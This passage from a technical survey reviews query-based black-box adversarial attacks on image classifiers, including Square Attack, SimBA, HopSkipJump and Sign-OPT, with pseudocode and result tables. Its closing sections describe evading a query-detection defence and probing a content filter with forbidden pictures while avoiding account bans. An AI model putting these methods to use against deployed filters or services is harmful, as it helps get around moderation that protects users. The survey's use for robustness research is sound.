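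The advantage of ODS comes from what the surrogate has learned, since ODS directions from untrained networks did not produce varied outputs in the target. Tashiro and colleagues also trained surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that did not overlap with those under attack. These surrogates still provided most of the benefit in a label-only attack that starts from an adversarial image and shrinks its difference from the original. After 10,000 queries, the median $\ell_2$ size of that difference was 4.30 with random directions, 0.98 with the mismatched surrogates and 0.57 with well-matched ones.

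Surrogates matter most when queries are very scarce. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries*, allowed fewer than ten queries per image. At that budget, in the $\ell_\infty$ setting, the bandit attack with tiles fooled VGG16 on only 5.7% of images and Square Attack on 38.2%. Yang and colleagues replace ODS's random weights with ones computed from the target's output probabilities. For the cross-entropy loss, the weight on each wrong class is the target's probability for that class, and the weight on the correct class is its probability minus one. One query is enough to compute all the weights, which the attacker then backpropagates through the surrogate. Yang and colleagues report success rates 16.1% higher in the $\ell_2$ setting and 31.3% higher in the $\ell_\infty$ setting than those of four earlier surrogate-guided attacks.

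An attacker can also combine several surrogates, as *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) does for label-only attacks. The estimate's accuracy then depends on each surrogate's cosine similarity with the true gradient.

### Learned distributions of changes

The remaining approach, *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019), instead searches for a probability distribution whose samples are likely to be adversarial. It draws a Gaussian pattern of 32 × 32 × 3 values, enlarges it if the image is bigger, and passes it through a function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. It then clips the result to the neighbourhood and queries the model. The NES formula shifts the mean of the Gaussian towards the patterns that worked best. Because clipping comes before the query, every query tests a permitted image, whereas ordinary NES may test points outside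 the neighbourhood and project only after the step.

With the default settings of 300 samples per step and up to 600 steps, the attack can use up to 180,000 queries per image. It succeeded on every image against six of 13 published defences and on more than 90% of images against five others. Against adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, it succeeded on only 47.9% of images, compared with 40.3% for NES and 46.9% for a white-box attack on the same model.

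Li and colleagues added their modifications to NES one at a time to find out which mattered. On a CIFAR-10 model that combined adversarial training with a special encoding of the pixels, NES succeeded on 42.3% of images. Clipping before the query raised this to 54.7%, and adding the function that keeps pixels in range raised it to 83.3%. Standardising the losses in each batch raised it to 90.9%, close to the full attack's 91.2%. CIFAR-10 images already have 32 × 32 × 3 values, so none of this gain came from searching fewer dimensions.

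Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict a good starting mean for each image, which cut the time per ImageNet image from 71 to 48 seconds. To make its training data, they first ran the attack on many other images. The per-image figures don't include those queries, so the network saves work overall only for an attacker with many images to attack.

*AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) samples changes that look more like image content. It uses a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into realistic images, trained only on clean images. The attack converts the input image to its noise code, samples codes around it, turns them back into images and clips them to the neighbourhood of the input. Training the flow takes 350 passes through the training images but no queries, and the same flow can be used against any classifier for that kind of image.

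The benefit depended on the target in tests on CIFAR-10 that allowed changes of up to 8/255 and at most 10,000 queries. The query averages include only images on which every compared attack succeeded.

| Target | NATTACK success | AdvFlow success | NATTACK queries | AdvFlow queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 99.4% | 238 | 949 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 39.0% | 41.2% | 875 | 422 |
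| "Fast" adversarial training | 36.9% | 40.2% | 973 | 437 |

AdvFlow needed about half as many queries on the adversarially trained models and four times as many on the ordinary one. On an ordinary classifier of house numbers, its success rate was 90.3%, compared with 98.8% for NATTACK. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers rely on different features, and that AdvFlow works through higher-level ones. If so, a developer who compares an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one should attack both with more than one kind of direction, because a single kind can favour one model.

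## Random search without a gradient estimate

The attacks described so far turn their queries into a gradient estimate before they move. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that later score-based attacks put more emphasis on direct search. These attacks use the same rule as Rastrigin's random search: change the input at random, and keep the change only if the loss goes up. With $\delta$ for the proposed change,

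$$x^{t+1}=\begin{cases}\Pi(x^t+\delta) & \text{if } L(\Pi(x^t+\delta))>L(x^t),\\ x^t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Random search usually takes one query to decide whether to accept a proposal, although Fu and colleagues point out that some attacks need several queries to generate one. If the proposal is rejected, the current point stays the same, whereas every direction sampled for an averaged gradient estimate affects the next step.

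On a linear loss, the accept-if-better rule has no inherent advantage over querying mirrored pairs. Half of all random proposals raise the loss, so the search takes an average of one step for every two queries. With a mirrored pair, it also takes two queries to determine which of two opposite directions raises the loss. If all steps have the same length, the two methods make the same average progress per query.

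The two methods differ when the loss curves. A search that follows a noisy gradient estimate can take steps that lower the loss. Accept-if-better search rejects such steps, but it slows down near a peak because fewer proposals raise the loss. At distance $r$ from a round peak, a step of length $\alpha$ raises the loss only if its cosine similarity with the direction to the peak exceeds $\alpha/(2r)$. In 268,203 dimensions, about 16% of random steps pass this test when the peak is 259 step lengths away, and about 2% pass at half that distance. Shorter steps raise the acceptance rate, so these attacks usually start with large changes and shrink them.

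### From single pixels to groups of signs

An early attack by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2017) was a greedy local search. It changed a few pixels at a time, kept the ones that lowered the correct class's score most, and then searched the neighbouring pixels. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe it as a naive policy, but it found adversarial examples without gradient information.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) made the idea more systematic with an attack called SimBA. SimBA picks directions at random, without repeats, from a fixed set of perpendicular directions, such as the individual colour values of the pixels. For each direction, it tries adding a small multiple of it to the input, and tries subtracting the same amount if adding didn't help. This takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared lengths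 of the steps add up, so after $T$ accepted steps of length $\alpha$ the change has an $\ell_2$ length of exactly $\alpha\sqrt T$.

On ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of ImageNet images with an average of 1,665 queries. The NES attack succeeded on 85.4% with an average of 28,174 queries, and the bandit attack on 80.5% with 5,251. A linear approximation of the loss explains little of this gap. If all slopes have the same size, 625 SimBA steps take about 940 queries and reach a cosine of 0.064 with the gradient, while NES reaches 0.056 with the same number of queries. The settings used for NES and the bandit attack probably mattered more.

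SimBA's weakness is that it can't undo an accepted step. With the published step length of 0.2, the change reaches a length of 5 after 625 accepted steps. If the limit is 5, the attack must then stop, even if some of the early steps now look poor.

A second version of SimBA uses low-frequency waves instead of pixels. Adding or subtracting the wave lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of waves, compared with 73% of pixel directions. In targeted attacks, the wave version needed a median of 4,854 queries, down from 7,038 with pixels, but it failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all images. Restricting the search to tiles involves the same trade-off.

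SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, stays at the corners of the permitted cube and changes only signs, so every change can be reversed. It first flips all the signs at once and keeps the flip if the loss rises. It then does the same with each half of the signs, each quarter and so on. Whether a flip raises the loss depends on the combined effect of all the values in the group, and those with steeper slopes count for more.

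A completed search is guaranteed to do at least as well as the fast gradient sign method if finite differences are accurate. For Inception-v3, completing it takes about a million queries, while flipping the values one by one would recover the same signs with 268,204. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use, and the attack depends on its early flips of large groups of values. These help because neighbouring slopes tend to have the same sign, so large groups often contain a clear majority. If the signs were unrelated, the early flips would be no better than NES. 127 queries would give a cosine of about 0.012 with the gradient, compared with 0.015 for 64 mirrored pairs.

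### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, also search the corners of the cube, but the groups they flip are squares at random positions. The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each moved up or down by $\epsilon$ at random in each colour. Then it proposes squares:

```
square_attack(L, x, ε, N):
    x' ← x + vertical stripes of +ε or −ε
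    best ← L(x')
    for i = 1 to N, until the label changes:
        h ← side length scheduled for proposal i
        z ← x' with a random h × h square replaced:
              in each colour, all of x + ε or all of x − ε
        if L(z) > best:                        (one query)
            x' ← z,  best ← L(z)
```

The attack also clips pixel values to the valid range. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so no mistake is permanent.

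At first, each square covers a share $p$ of the image, normally 5%. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 proposals. On a 299 × 299 image, the squares are 67 pixels wide at the start, 24 after 200 proposals and 4 after 8,000. The exact starting size is not critical. On ResNet-50, the attack averaged fewer than 140 queries and had no failures at every starting value of $p$ from 1.25% to 40%.

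Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the corners of the cube because successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks usually end up there. Every proposal uses the full perturbation allowance, so the attack doesn't have to move outward from the centre in small steps. However, it can't find an adversarial example that exists only in the interior.

The argument for squares is based on how convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels it covers, and changing that sum as much as possible requires changing all of those pixels. Among shapes with the same area, a square has the most positions where the filter fits entirely inside. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square has 16 such positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle has 14, and a 2 × 18 strip has none. The argument is only suggestive, since it gives an upper bound for the first layer. A filter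 that detects edges may have weights that sum to zero, in which case changing a square evenly affects the filter's output only at the square's border.

The reason for using one sign per colour is more convincing. If the gradient is constant across an $h\times h$ square, changing every value in the same direction has a total effect proportional to $h^2$, while independent random signs mostly cancel and leave about $0.8h$. For a square 24 pixels wide, that is 576 compared with 19.

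Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices separately on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the target and $\epsilon=0.05$. No version failed on any image.

| Changed region | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
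| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Keeping the changed pixels together made the largest difference. Squares did only modestly better than rectangles, so the exact shape matters less than one might expect from the filter argument. The stripes mainly help on easy images. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images before any search.

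### A convergence proof for a slower variant

The paper also proves that this kind of search converges, under assumptions that the attack itself does not quite meet. Suppose that the loss is smooth, with $K$ limiting how fast its gradient can change, that there is no limit on the change to the input, and that the proposals average to zero. If $\gamma_t$ is the step size, the proposals must also satisfy

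$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|^2\le C\gamma_t^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\delta_t\cdot v|\ge\tilde C\gamma_t\|v\|\ \text{ for every vector } v,$$

where $C$ and $\tilde C$ are positive constants. The first condition limits the size of the proposals. The second requires them to have some component along every possible gradient, on average, so that the search can't miss one completely. With $\gamma_t=\gamma/\sqrt T$, the smallest expected gradient length over the run is then at most

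$$\frac{2}{\gamma\tilde C\sqrt T}\left(\mathbb{E}\,L(x_{T+1})-L(x_0)+\frac{\gamma^2CK}{2}\right).$$

The bound shrinks as $T$ grows, so a long enough search gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, though that point is not necessarily an adversarial example.

Squares with one sign per colour violate the second condition. If the gradient alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ like a chessboard, its values cancel in every 2 × 2 square, and the proposal has no component along it. (The paper writes this pattern as $(-1)^{kl}$ for row $k$ and column $l$, which sums to 2 over such a square. The pattern $(-1)^{k+l}$ gives the intended zero.)

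Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid this problem by proving the result for a variant that draws an independent sign for each value in the square and lets squares wrap around the edges of the image. Random signs can't cancel against every pattern at once. But independent signs also raised the average from 73 queries to 153 in the comparison above. The attack people use in practice is faster because it relies on gradients being smooth, and it has no guarantee if they aren't.

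### Results against gradient estimation

The main comparison used 1,000 ImageNet images and a cap of 10,000 queries. Each attack's averages include only its own successes. "SimBA" here refers to the version that uses waves.

| Limit | Attack | Inception-v3 failures | Inception-v3 queries | ResNet-50 failures | ResNet-50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | Bandit | 3.4% | 957 | 1.4% | 727 |
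| $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 0.1% | 129 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | Square | 0.3% | 197 | 0.0% | 73 |
| $\ell_2$, 5 | Bandit | 9.8% | 1,486 | 6.8% | 939 |
| $\ell_2$, 5 | SimBA | 35.5% | 651 | 12.7% | 582 |
| $\ell_2$, 5 | Square | 7.1% | 1,100 | 0.7% | 616 |

SimBA's low query counts in the $\ell_2$ rows are misleading because it failed on the harder images. On the Inception-v3 images where all three $\ell_2$ attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA averaged 647. SimBA's success rate stopped rising once its changes reached the limit, as expected, because it can't undo its steps.

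The bandit attack does better here than in its original paper because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed a bug. The published code chose the test images using a network without the input scaling it was trained with. The fix lowered the attack's failure rate on VGG-16 in the $\ell_2$ setting from 17.2% to 10.2%. The bug may partly explain the bandit attack's surprisingly poor result compared with NES on that network, although it could also have affected the NES figure.

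An $\ell_2$ ball limits the combined size of all changes, so the $\ell_2$ version of Square Attack removes the change from one square to allow a larger change in another. It works well in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success, but it is weaker in targeted ones. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a cap of 60,000 queries, it failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 25.5% for SimBA and 24.5% for the bandit attack. The targeted $\ell_\infty$ version had no failures within 100,000 queries and averaged 4,584, about half as many as SignHunter.

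Targeted attacks also needed a different loss, cross-entropy instead of the margin loss. With the margin loss, the strongest competing class kept changing during the search, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that updates aimed at one class cancelled those aimed at another. Cross-entropy takes all the classes into account.

### When the local gradient misleads

Random search has its clearest advantage over gradient estimation on models whose gradients are flat or point the wrong way near the input, a problem known as gradient masking. An estimate with a small sampling radius reproduces the misleading gradient, no matter how many directions it averages. Square Attack instead tests changes as large as the perturbation limit allows.

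Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST model trained to withstand $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3, but they limited the attacks to $\ell_2$ changes of up to 2.5. Projected gradient ascent with 100 restarts reduced the model's robust accuracy to 36.0%, the bandit attack to 32.4%, and a single run of Square Attack to 2.4%.

On the same model, two attacks that don't estimate a gradient still failed on most inputs. SimBA, which takes small steps, left accuracy at 75.8%, and SignHunter left it at 94.9%. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which under this limit is $2.5/28\approx0.09$, and the model had been trained on much larger changes of that kind. The attacker therefore needs proposals that are large enough and of the right shape, as well as a rule for accepting them.

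Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, reached the same conclusion about such models with a different kind of random search. The search needs white-box access and works on networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a huge number of regions and is linear inside each one. Finding the smallest $\ell_2$ change that alters the label within a region is a convex problem, so a standard type of solver can find the best solution in that region.

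The attack samples regions because there are too many to check them all. It starts from a training image of another class and moves along the line towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary. Then it picks a random point near the best adversarial example so far, solves the problem in the region around that point, and keeps the solution if it is closer to the original image. On MNIST it searched up to 500 regions from each of five starting images.

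On an MNIST model with the same kind of $\ell_\infty$ training, at an $\ell_2$ limit of 2, the region search left 3.2% robust accuracy. The best rival, projected gradient ascent with 10,000 restarts, left 53.6%, so anyone relying on it would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. On CIFAR-10, where the gradients were less misleading, the region search was never more than 1.4 percentage points worse than the best attack, but on average it was no better than a strong gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner. It also took 150 hours for 500 images on one graphics processor, compared with 55 for the longest run of that attack. Square Attack, using only scores and 10,000 queries per image, reduced robust accuracy to 16.7% on a similar MNIST model at the same $\ell_2$ limit of 2, so it is a useful first check that needs much less computation. A standard set of robustness tests now includes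 it.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports one such check. Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning resisted projected gradient ascent much better than classifiers with ordinary training, but the advantage almost vanished under Square Attack (11.96% versus 11.6%). When both kinds of training included adversarial examples, a clear difference remained (32.41% versus 19.55%).

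### Recent comparisons

An attacker with a good surrogate model can usually do better than random search. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested 29 query-based attacks, including label-only ones, in a common framework. Square Attack was the best of the random searches that use scores, and SignHunter was the best of the attacks the benchmark classes as gradient estimators. MCG, which uses surrogates, did best overall, and P-RGF came close. The benchmark covers only attacks published up to 2023.

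In 2026, Square Attack was still the benchmark for attacks without a surrogate model. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, compared it with their own attack, RIBA. After each query, RIBA trains a tiny network to predict the loss from the change to the image, then uses it to adjust the distribution from which it samples the next change. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, RIBA and Square Attack always succeeded. The median number of queries was 50 for RIBA, 67 for Square Attack and 116 for SimBA. Krone and colleagues had tuned RIBA on the same type of classifier and dataset but ran the other attacks with their suggested settings, so RIBA's lead of 17 queries over Square Attack is not strong evidence that it is a better method.

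The ImageNet results are more informative, because RIBA kept almost all of its CIFAR-10 settings. It needed 22.5% fewer queries at the median to fool ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Transformers divide an image into patches and compare them with one another instead of sliding small filters across it, so there is less reason to use squares and stripes against them. On Inception-v3, a convolutional network, Square Attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with an average of 221 queries, close to its result from 2019.

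## Searching when only the predicted label is returned

The attacks so far all compare scores, but when the model returns only a label, nearby points usually give the same result. Let $\phi(z)$ be $+1$ if the image $z$ is adversarial and $-1$ if it is not. Around a correctly classified image, $\phi$ is $-1$ at every nearby point, so both points in a mirrored pair have the same value and the gradient estimate is zero however many directions the attacker draws. $\phi$ changes only at the decision boundary, the surface where the model's prediction switches from one class to another. An attacker can either turn many labels into a score or search along the boundary.

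### Counting how often a label survives

In the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues, the score measures how well the target label withstands random noise. If the service returns a ranked list of $k$ labels, let $R(x)$ be $k$ minus the target's rank. The attacker adds noise to the image $m$ times and averages:

$$\hat S(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}R(x+\mu\delta_i),$$

where every entry of $\delta_i$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$. When the service returns a single label, $\hat S$ is, up to a constant, the share of noisy copies that keep the target label. The attacker then uses this score in the NES estimator in place of a probability.

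The share is zero almost everywhere outside the target class, so the attack has to start inside it. Ilyas and colleagues took their method from an easier case, where the service shows scores for only a few top classes. The attack begins with a photograph of the target class, then alternates between pulling the image into a smaller cube around the original and raising the target's score to keep it on the visible list. The cube shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 by at most 0.001 at a time, which takes at least 450 rounds.

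This attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision. It started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. Every pixel value in that picture was within 0.1 of its value in the original photograph of the skiers.

The median search on ImageNet took 49,624 queries when the top class and its probability were visible (93.6% success) and 2.7 million when only the label was visible (90% success). Almost all of the increase comes from querying 50 noisy copies of the image to estimate each score, since 50 times 49,624 is 2.48 million.

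The noise changes each pixel value by at most 0.001, which moves the image only about 0.0006 towards or away from the boundary. When the image is more than about 0.002 from the boundary, nearly all copies get the same label, and the count can't be used to estimate the slope. So this attack has to stay close to the boundary too.

### A random walk along the boundary

The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) doesn't use scores. It starts from an image that is already adversarial, even if it is far from the original, and moves it closer to the original. For an untargeted attack, the starting image is random noise that the model doesn't assign to the original's class. For a targeted attack, it is any image of the target class.

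At each step, the attack moves sideways in a random direction, keeping the same distance from the original, then takes a small step towards the original. It keeps the new image only if that image is still adversarial. Where the boundary is flat, about half the sideways moves stay on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the moves are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, and the attack shortens them. It adjusts the inward step in a similar way and stops when that step is close to zero.

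Given enough queries, the walk works well. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per input value was $1.0\times10^{-7}$, an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.12. The white-box attacks DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner reached $0.75\times10^{-7}$ and $2.2\times10^{-7}$, respectively. But according to *Rewriting the Budget*, the walk needed more than 100,000 queries on images of this size. A rejected proposal shows that a direction leads out of the adversarial region, but the attack doesn't use that information again.

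### Averaging signed directions

*HopSkipJumpAttack* keeps the rejected points. From a point $z$ on the boundary, the attacker draws $n$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1, tests a point a small distance $\delta$ along each, and averages the signed directions:

$$\hat v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(z+\delta u_i)\,u_i .$$

Directions that lead into the adversarial region count positively and the others negatively. On a flat boundary, the sideways parts cancel on average and leave the perpendicular, which is also the direction of the margin loss's gradient at $z$. In the $\ell_2$ version, the full cycle is:

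```
hop_skip_jump(φ, x, z):                    (z: any adversarial image)
    for t = 1, 2, 3, …:
        δ ← ‖z − x‖ / d
        z ← binary_search(z, x)            (stop just on the adversarial side)
        draw n = 100·√t directions u_i of length 1
        s_i ← φ(z + δ·u_i)                 (n queries)
        v ← Σ (s_i − mean of s)·u_i, scaled to length 1
        ξ ← ‖z − x‖ / √t
        while φ(z + ξ·v) = −1:  ξ ← ξ/2    (one query per test)
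        z ← z + ξ·v
    return binary_search(z, x)
```

The step along $v$ moves the image deeper into the adversarial region, so the next binary search can move it towards the original. At the boundary point closest to the original, the line to the original is perpendicular to the boundary, so the cycle can make no further progress.

The binary search repeatedly halves the line segment between $z$ and the original until the remaining bracket is $d^{-3/2}$ of the segment's starting length. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with $d=150{,}528$, that takes 26 queries. *PopSkipJump* describes the sampling radius as $\sqrt d$ times the width of this bracket. A random direction has only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length perpendicular to the boundary, so the test points move about one bracket width towards or away from the boundary, which is also the most the search can have missed it by.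 Even in the worst case, about 16% of them land on the far side of the boundary. With a much smaller radius, the test points could all return the same label, while with a much larger one the boundary's curvature would distort the estimate. Subtracting the mean of the labels reduces the noise when the split is uneven.

If the current image is 10 away from the original, a test point at this radius differs from the current image by about 0.0000002 per pixel value, or about 1/20,000 of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. A service that accepts only such files would receive the same picture every time, so the attacker would need a far larger radius, which would increase the error from curvature.

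In the comparison below, Opt is an earlier label-only attack that measures the distance to the boundary along different directions. The figures are median $\ell_2$ distances from the original for 100 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the target.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Untargeted | Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
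| Untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Targeted | Opt | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| Targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A thousand queries allow only about five HopSkipJump cycles. Targeted attacks start from an unrelated photograph, so they have much more distance to cover, and they can get stuck in a poor local minimum on the way.

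HopSkipJump never uses a gradient of the model, so it also works on models that have none. One test target rounded every pixel of a handwritten digit to black or white, then classified the result with a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees. With 25,000 queries, HopSkipJump fooled the more robust of two versions within an $\ell_2$ distance of 3 on 99% of images, while the Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5.

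A label-only attack can also show that a white-box test is weak. On an adversarially trained MNIST model with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, while the basic iterative method, which uses true gradients, succeeded on 7.4%.

### What one bit per query costs

A label gives the sign of a slope but not its size. Suppose that the boundary is flat, that $z$ lies exactly on it, and that $u_1$ is the part of a Gaussian direction $u$ perpendicular to the boundary. Each signed direction then adds $|u_1|$ to the estimate along the perpendicular, which averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, and it adds random sideways movement with a squared length of about $d$. For $n$ far below $d$, this gives

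$$\cos(\hat v,g)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{n}{d}} ,$$

which also follows from the formulas in *Rewriting the Budget* when all queries have the same price. Exact slopes give $\sqrt{n/d}$. Losing the sizes therefore reduces the cosine by a fifth, and an attacker needs $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times as many directions to make up for it.

At the decision boundary, labels are almost as informative as scores for the same number of queries. A label takes one query, while a mirrored pair of scores takes two. With 100 queries to Inception-v3 on one image, labels at the boundary give a cosine of 0.0154, compared with 0.0137 for mirrored scores and 0.0192 for one-sided scores.

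The same calculation shows that the survival count uses labels inefficiently. With 50 noisy copies on each side of a mirrored pair, the attacker uses 100 labels to measure a single direction. At the published noise levels, this raises that direction's contribution to the squared cosine from 64% to about 88% of what an exact slope would contribute. Using those labels to test 100 different directions once each would give a squared cosine more than 70 times as high.

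Label-only access handicaps attackers mainly by forcing them to work at the decision boundary. An attacker with scores can start at the original image and see whether a change helps long before the label flips. Square Attack uses scores this way, and it needed an average of 616 queries to fool ResNet-50 within an $\ell_2$ distance of 5. After 1,000 queries, the median distance for HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, was still almost twice that limit.

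### Searching over directions

*Sign-OPT* treats the problem as a choice of direction. Let $g(\theta)$ be the distance from the original image $x_0$ to the boundary along direction $\theta$. The closest adversarial example lies along the direction with the smallest $g$, so the attacker wants to know how $g$ changes with $\theta$. Each measurement of $g$ requires a binary search, and the older Opt attack ran one for every random direction it tested.

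Sign-OPT gets the sign of the change from one query. It turns $\theta$ slightly towards a random direction $u$ and tests the point at the old distance along the new line. If the label there is still correct, the boundary is farther away along that line, and the sign is $+1$. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer, and the sign is $-1$. The attacker averages the signed directions,

$$\hat g=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta+\epsilon u_q)-g(\theta)\big)\,u_q ,$$

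moves $\theta$ the opposite way, and measures the new distance once. (Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant, not the limit on the change.) Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, give 200 as the typical value of $Q$. On a 224 × 224 image and a flat boundary, 200 signs give a cosine of about 0.03.

Sign-OPT takes nearly the same measurement as HopSkipJump, since both attacks record which side of the decision boundary a random nearby point falls on. Sign-OPT's test points all lie at the same distance from the original input, so the attack can estimate only the component of the boundary's normal at right angles to the search direction $\theta$, which is the only component it needs to turn $\theta$.

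### Smaller search spaces and better starts

Such attacks use most of their queries to estimate the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, so *QEBA* (2020) samples directions from a small subspace. *Hard-label Manifolds* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2021) samples at a smaller image size and enlarges the result, which reduced queries by up to 28% for HopSkipJump and 76% for Sign-OPT on robust models.

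A more elaborate version came in May 2026 from Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. An autoencoder $G$ trained on ImageNet turns the original $x_0$ into a code $z_s$, and the attack searches among codes. To test a code $z$, it queries

$$x_0+G(z)-G(z_s),$$

so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors mostly cancel and the fine detail of the original survives. Each step estimates the boundary's perpendicular from $30\sqrt t$ signed directions in the space of codes. The attack then searches a semicircle whose diameter runs from $z_s$ to the current code. Every other point on the arc is closer to $z_s$, so the search can't lose ground there, however the boundary curves. It takes this step from an earlier attack, CGBA, which works on pixels.

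These are median $\ell_2$ distances on ResNet-50, over 200 images for each goal:

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 34.9 | 3.1 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| HopSkipJump | 23.9 | 3.4 | 60.6 | 18.2 |
| CGBA | 19.9 | 5.3 | 87.2 | 74.1 |
| Latent attack | 4.5 | 1.8 | 64.2 | 11.2 |

Khine and colleagues report a sixfold reduction for targeted attacks on ResNet-50. This matches the comparison with CGBA, but HopSkipJump's median was only 1.6 times the latent attack's. HopSkipJump also did much worse in their tests than in its own paper, where its untargeted median on ResNet-50 was 9.75 after 1,000 queries. The two papers used different images, so their figures are not directly comparable.

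The latent attack's lead can also disappear as the budget grows. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, it was ahead of CGBA after 1,000 queries (8.9 versus 10.1) but well behind after 10,000 (2.9 versus 1.4). This usually happens when a small search space excludes the best solutions. Khine and colleagues argue that adding a difference of two decoded images expands the space from $k$ dimensions to as many as $2k$. But their theorem gives only an upper limit, which applies when both codes vary. In an attack on one image, the code $z_s$ is fixed, so the possible changes still have at most $k$ dimensions.

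In January 2026, Liu and colleagues focused on the start of the search and on budgets below 100 queries. Their attack builds on RayS. Like SignHunter, RayS flips signs in ever smaller blocks, but it keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. RayS starts with every sign positive, whereas Liu and colleagues choose the first pattern from the clean image's frequencies, which takes no queries. Their later flips follow the regions of that pattern, because a block that cuts across them can mix slopes of opposite sign, whose effects cancel. They report that Blacklight, a defence that looks for series of similar queries, detected none of their attacks.

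Their theory bounds the number of random guesses needed for a 50% chance of finding a sign pattern that has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient on a CIFAR-10 image. The bound is about 15 trillion guesses (printed in the paper as $1.5^{13}$, which is less than 200). It is loose, and a normal approximation gives a number closer to 50 million. Averaging about 49 signed directions at a flat boundary reaches the same cosine.

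### When some answers cost more than others

When an attacker tests a content filter by posting forbidden pictures, each picture the filter catches brings the attacker closer to losing the account. The filter catches about half the queries of an ordinary label-only attack, so an account that closes after ten violations lasts about 20 queries. Earlier "stealthy" attacks minimised only violations and could make a million other queries for every hundred violations. *Rewriting the Budget* points out that these other queries add up too. At a limit of 2,400 posts a day, one account would take more than 400 days to make a million queries.

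The paper counts a caught query as $c^*$ queries and every other query as one, then minimises the total. It first changes the binary search, so that the attacker tests a point $1/(c^*+1)$ of the way from the adversarial end instead of the midpoint. With $c^*=1{,}000$, an uncaught query removes only about a thousandth of the interval, but a caught one removes all but about a thousandth. Ordinary binary search gave a total about 2.5 times as high for that value of $c^*$.

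The other change moves the sampling centre off the boundary into the adversarial region, so fewer test points are expensive. The rare expensive answers then carry more information, and the estimate gives them more weight. On a flat boundary with $c^*=1{,}000$, the best shift leaves only about 0.4% of the test points on the expensive side. For the same total cost, the squared cosine is about 5.5 times what sampling around the boundary would give.

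At that value of $c^*$, a budget of 250,000 allows only about 500 ordinary queries. In one set of ImageNet tests with this budget, HopSkipJump reached a median $\ell_2$ distance of 23.72. Shifting the samples reduced it to 14.62, and also changing the binary search reduced it to 12.28. With $c^*=2$ and a budget of 10,000, the two changes together reduced the median only from 2.24 to 2.13.

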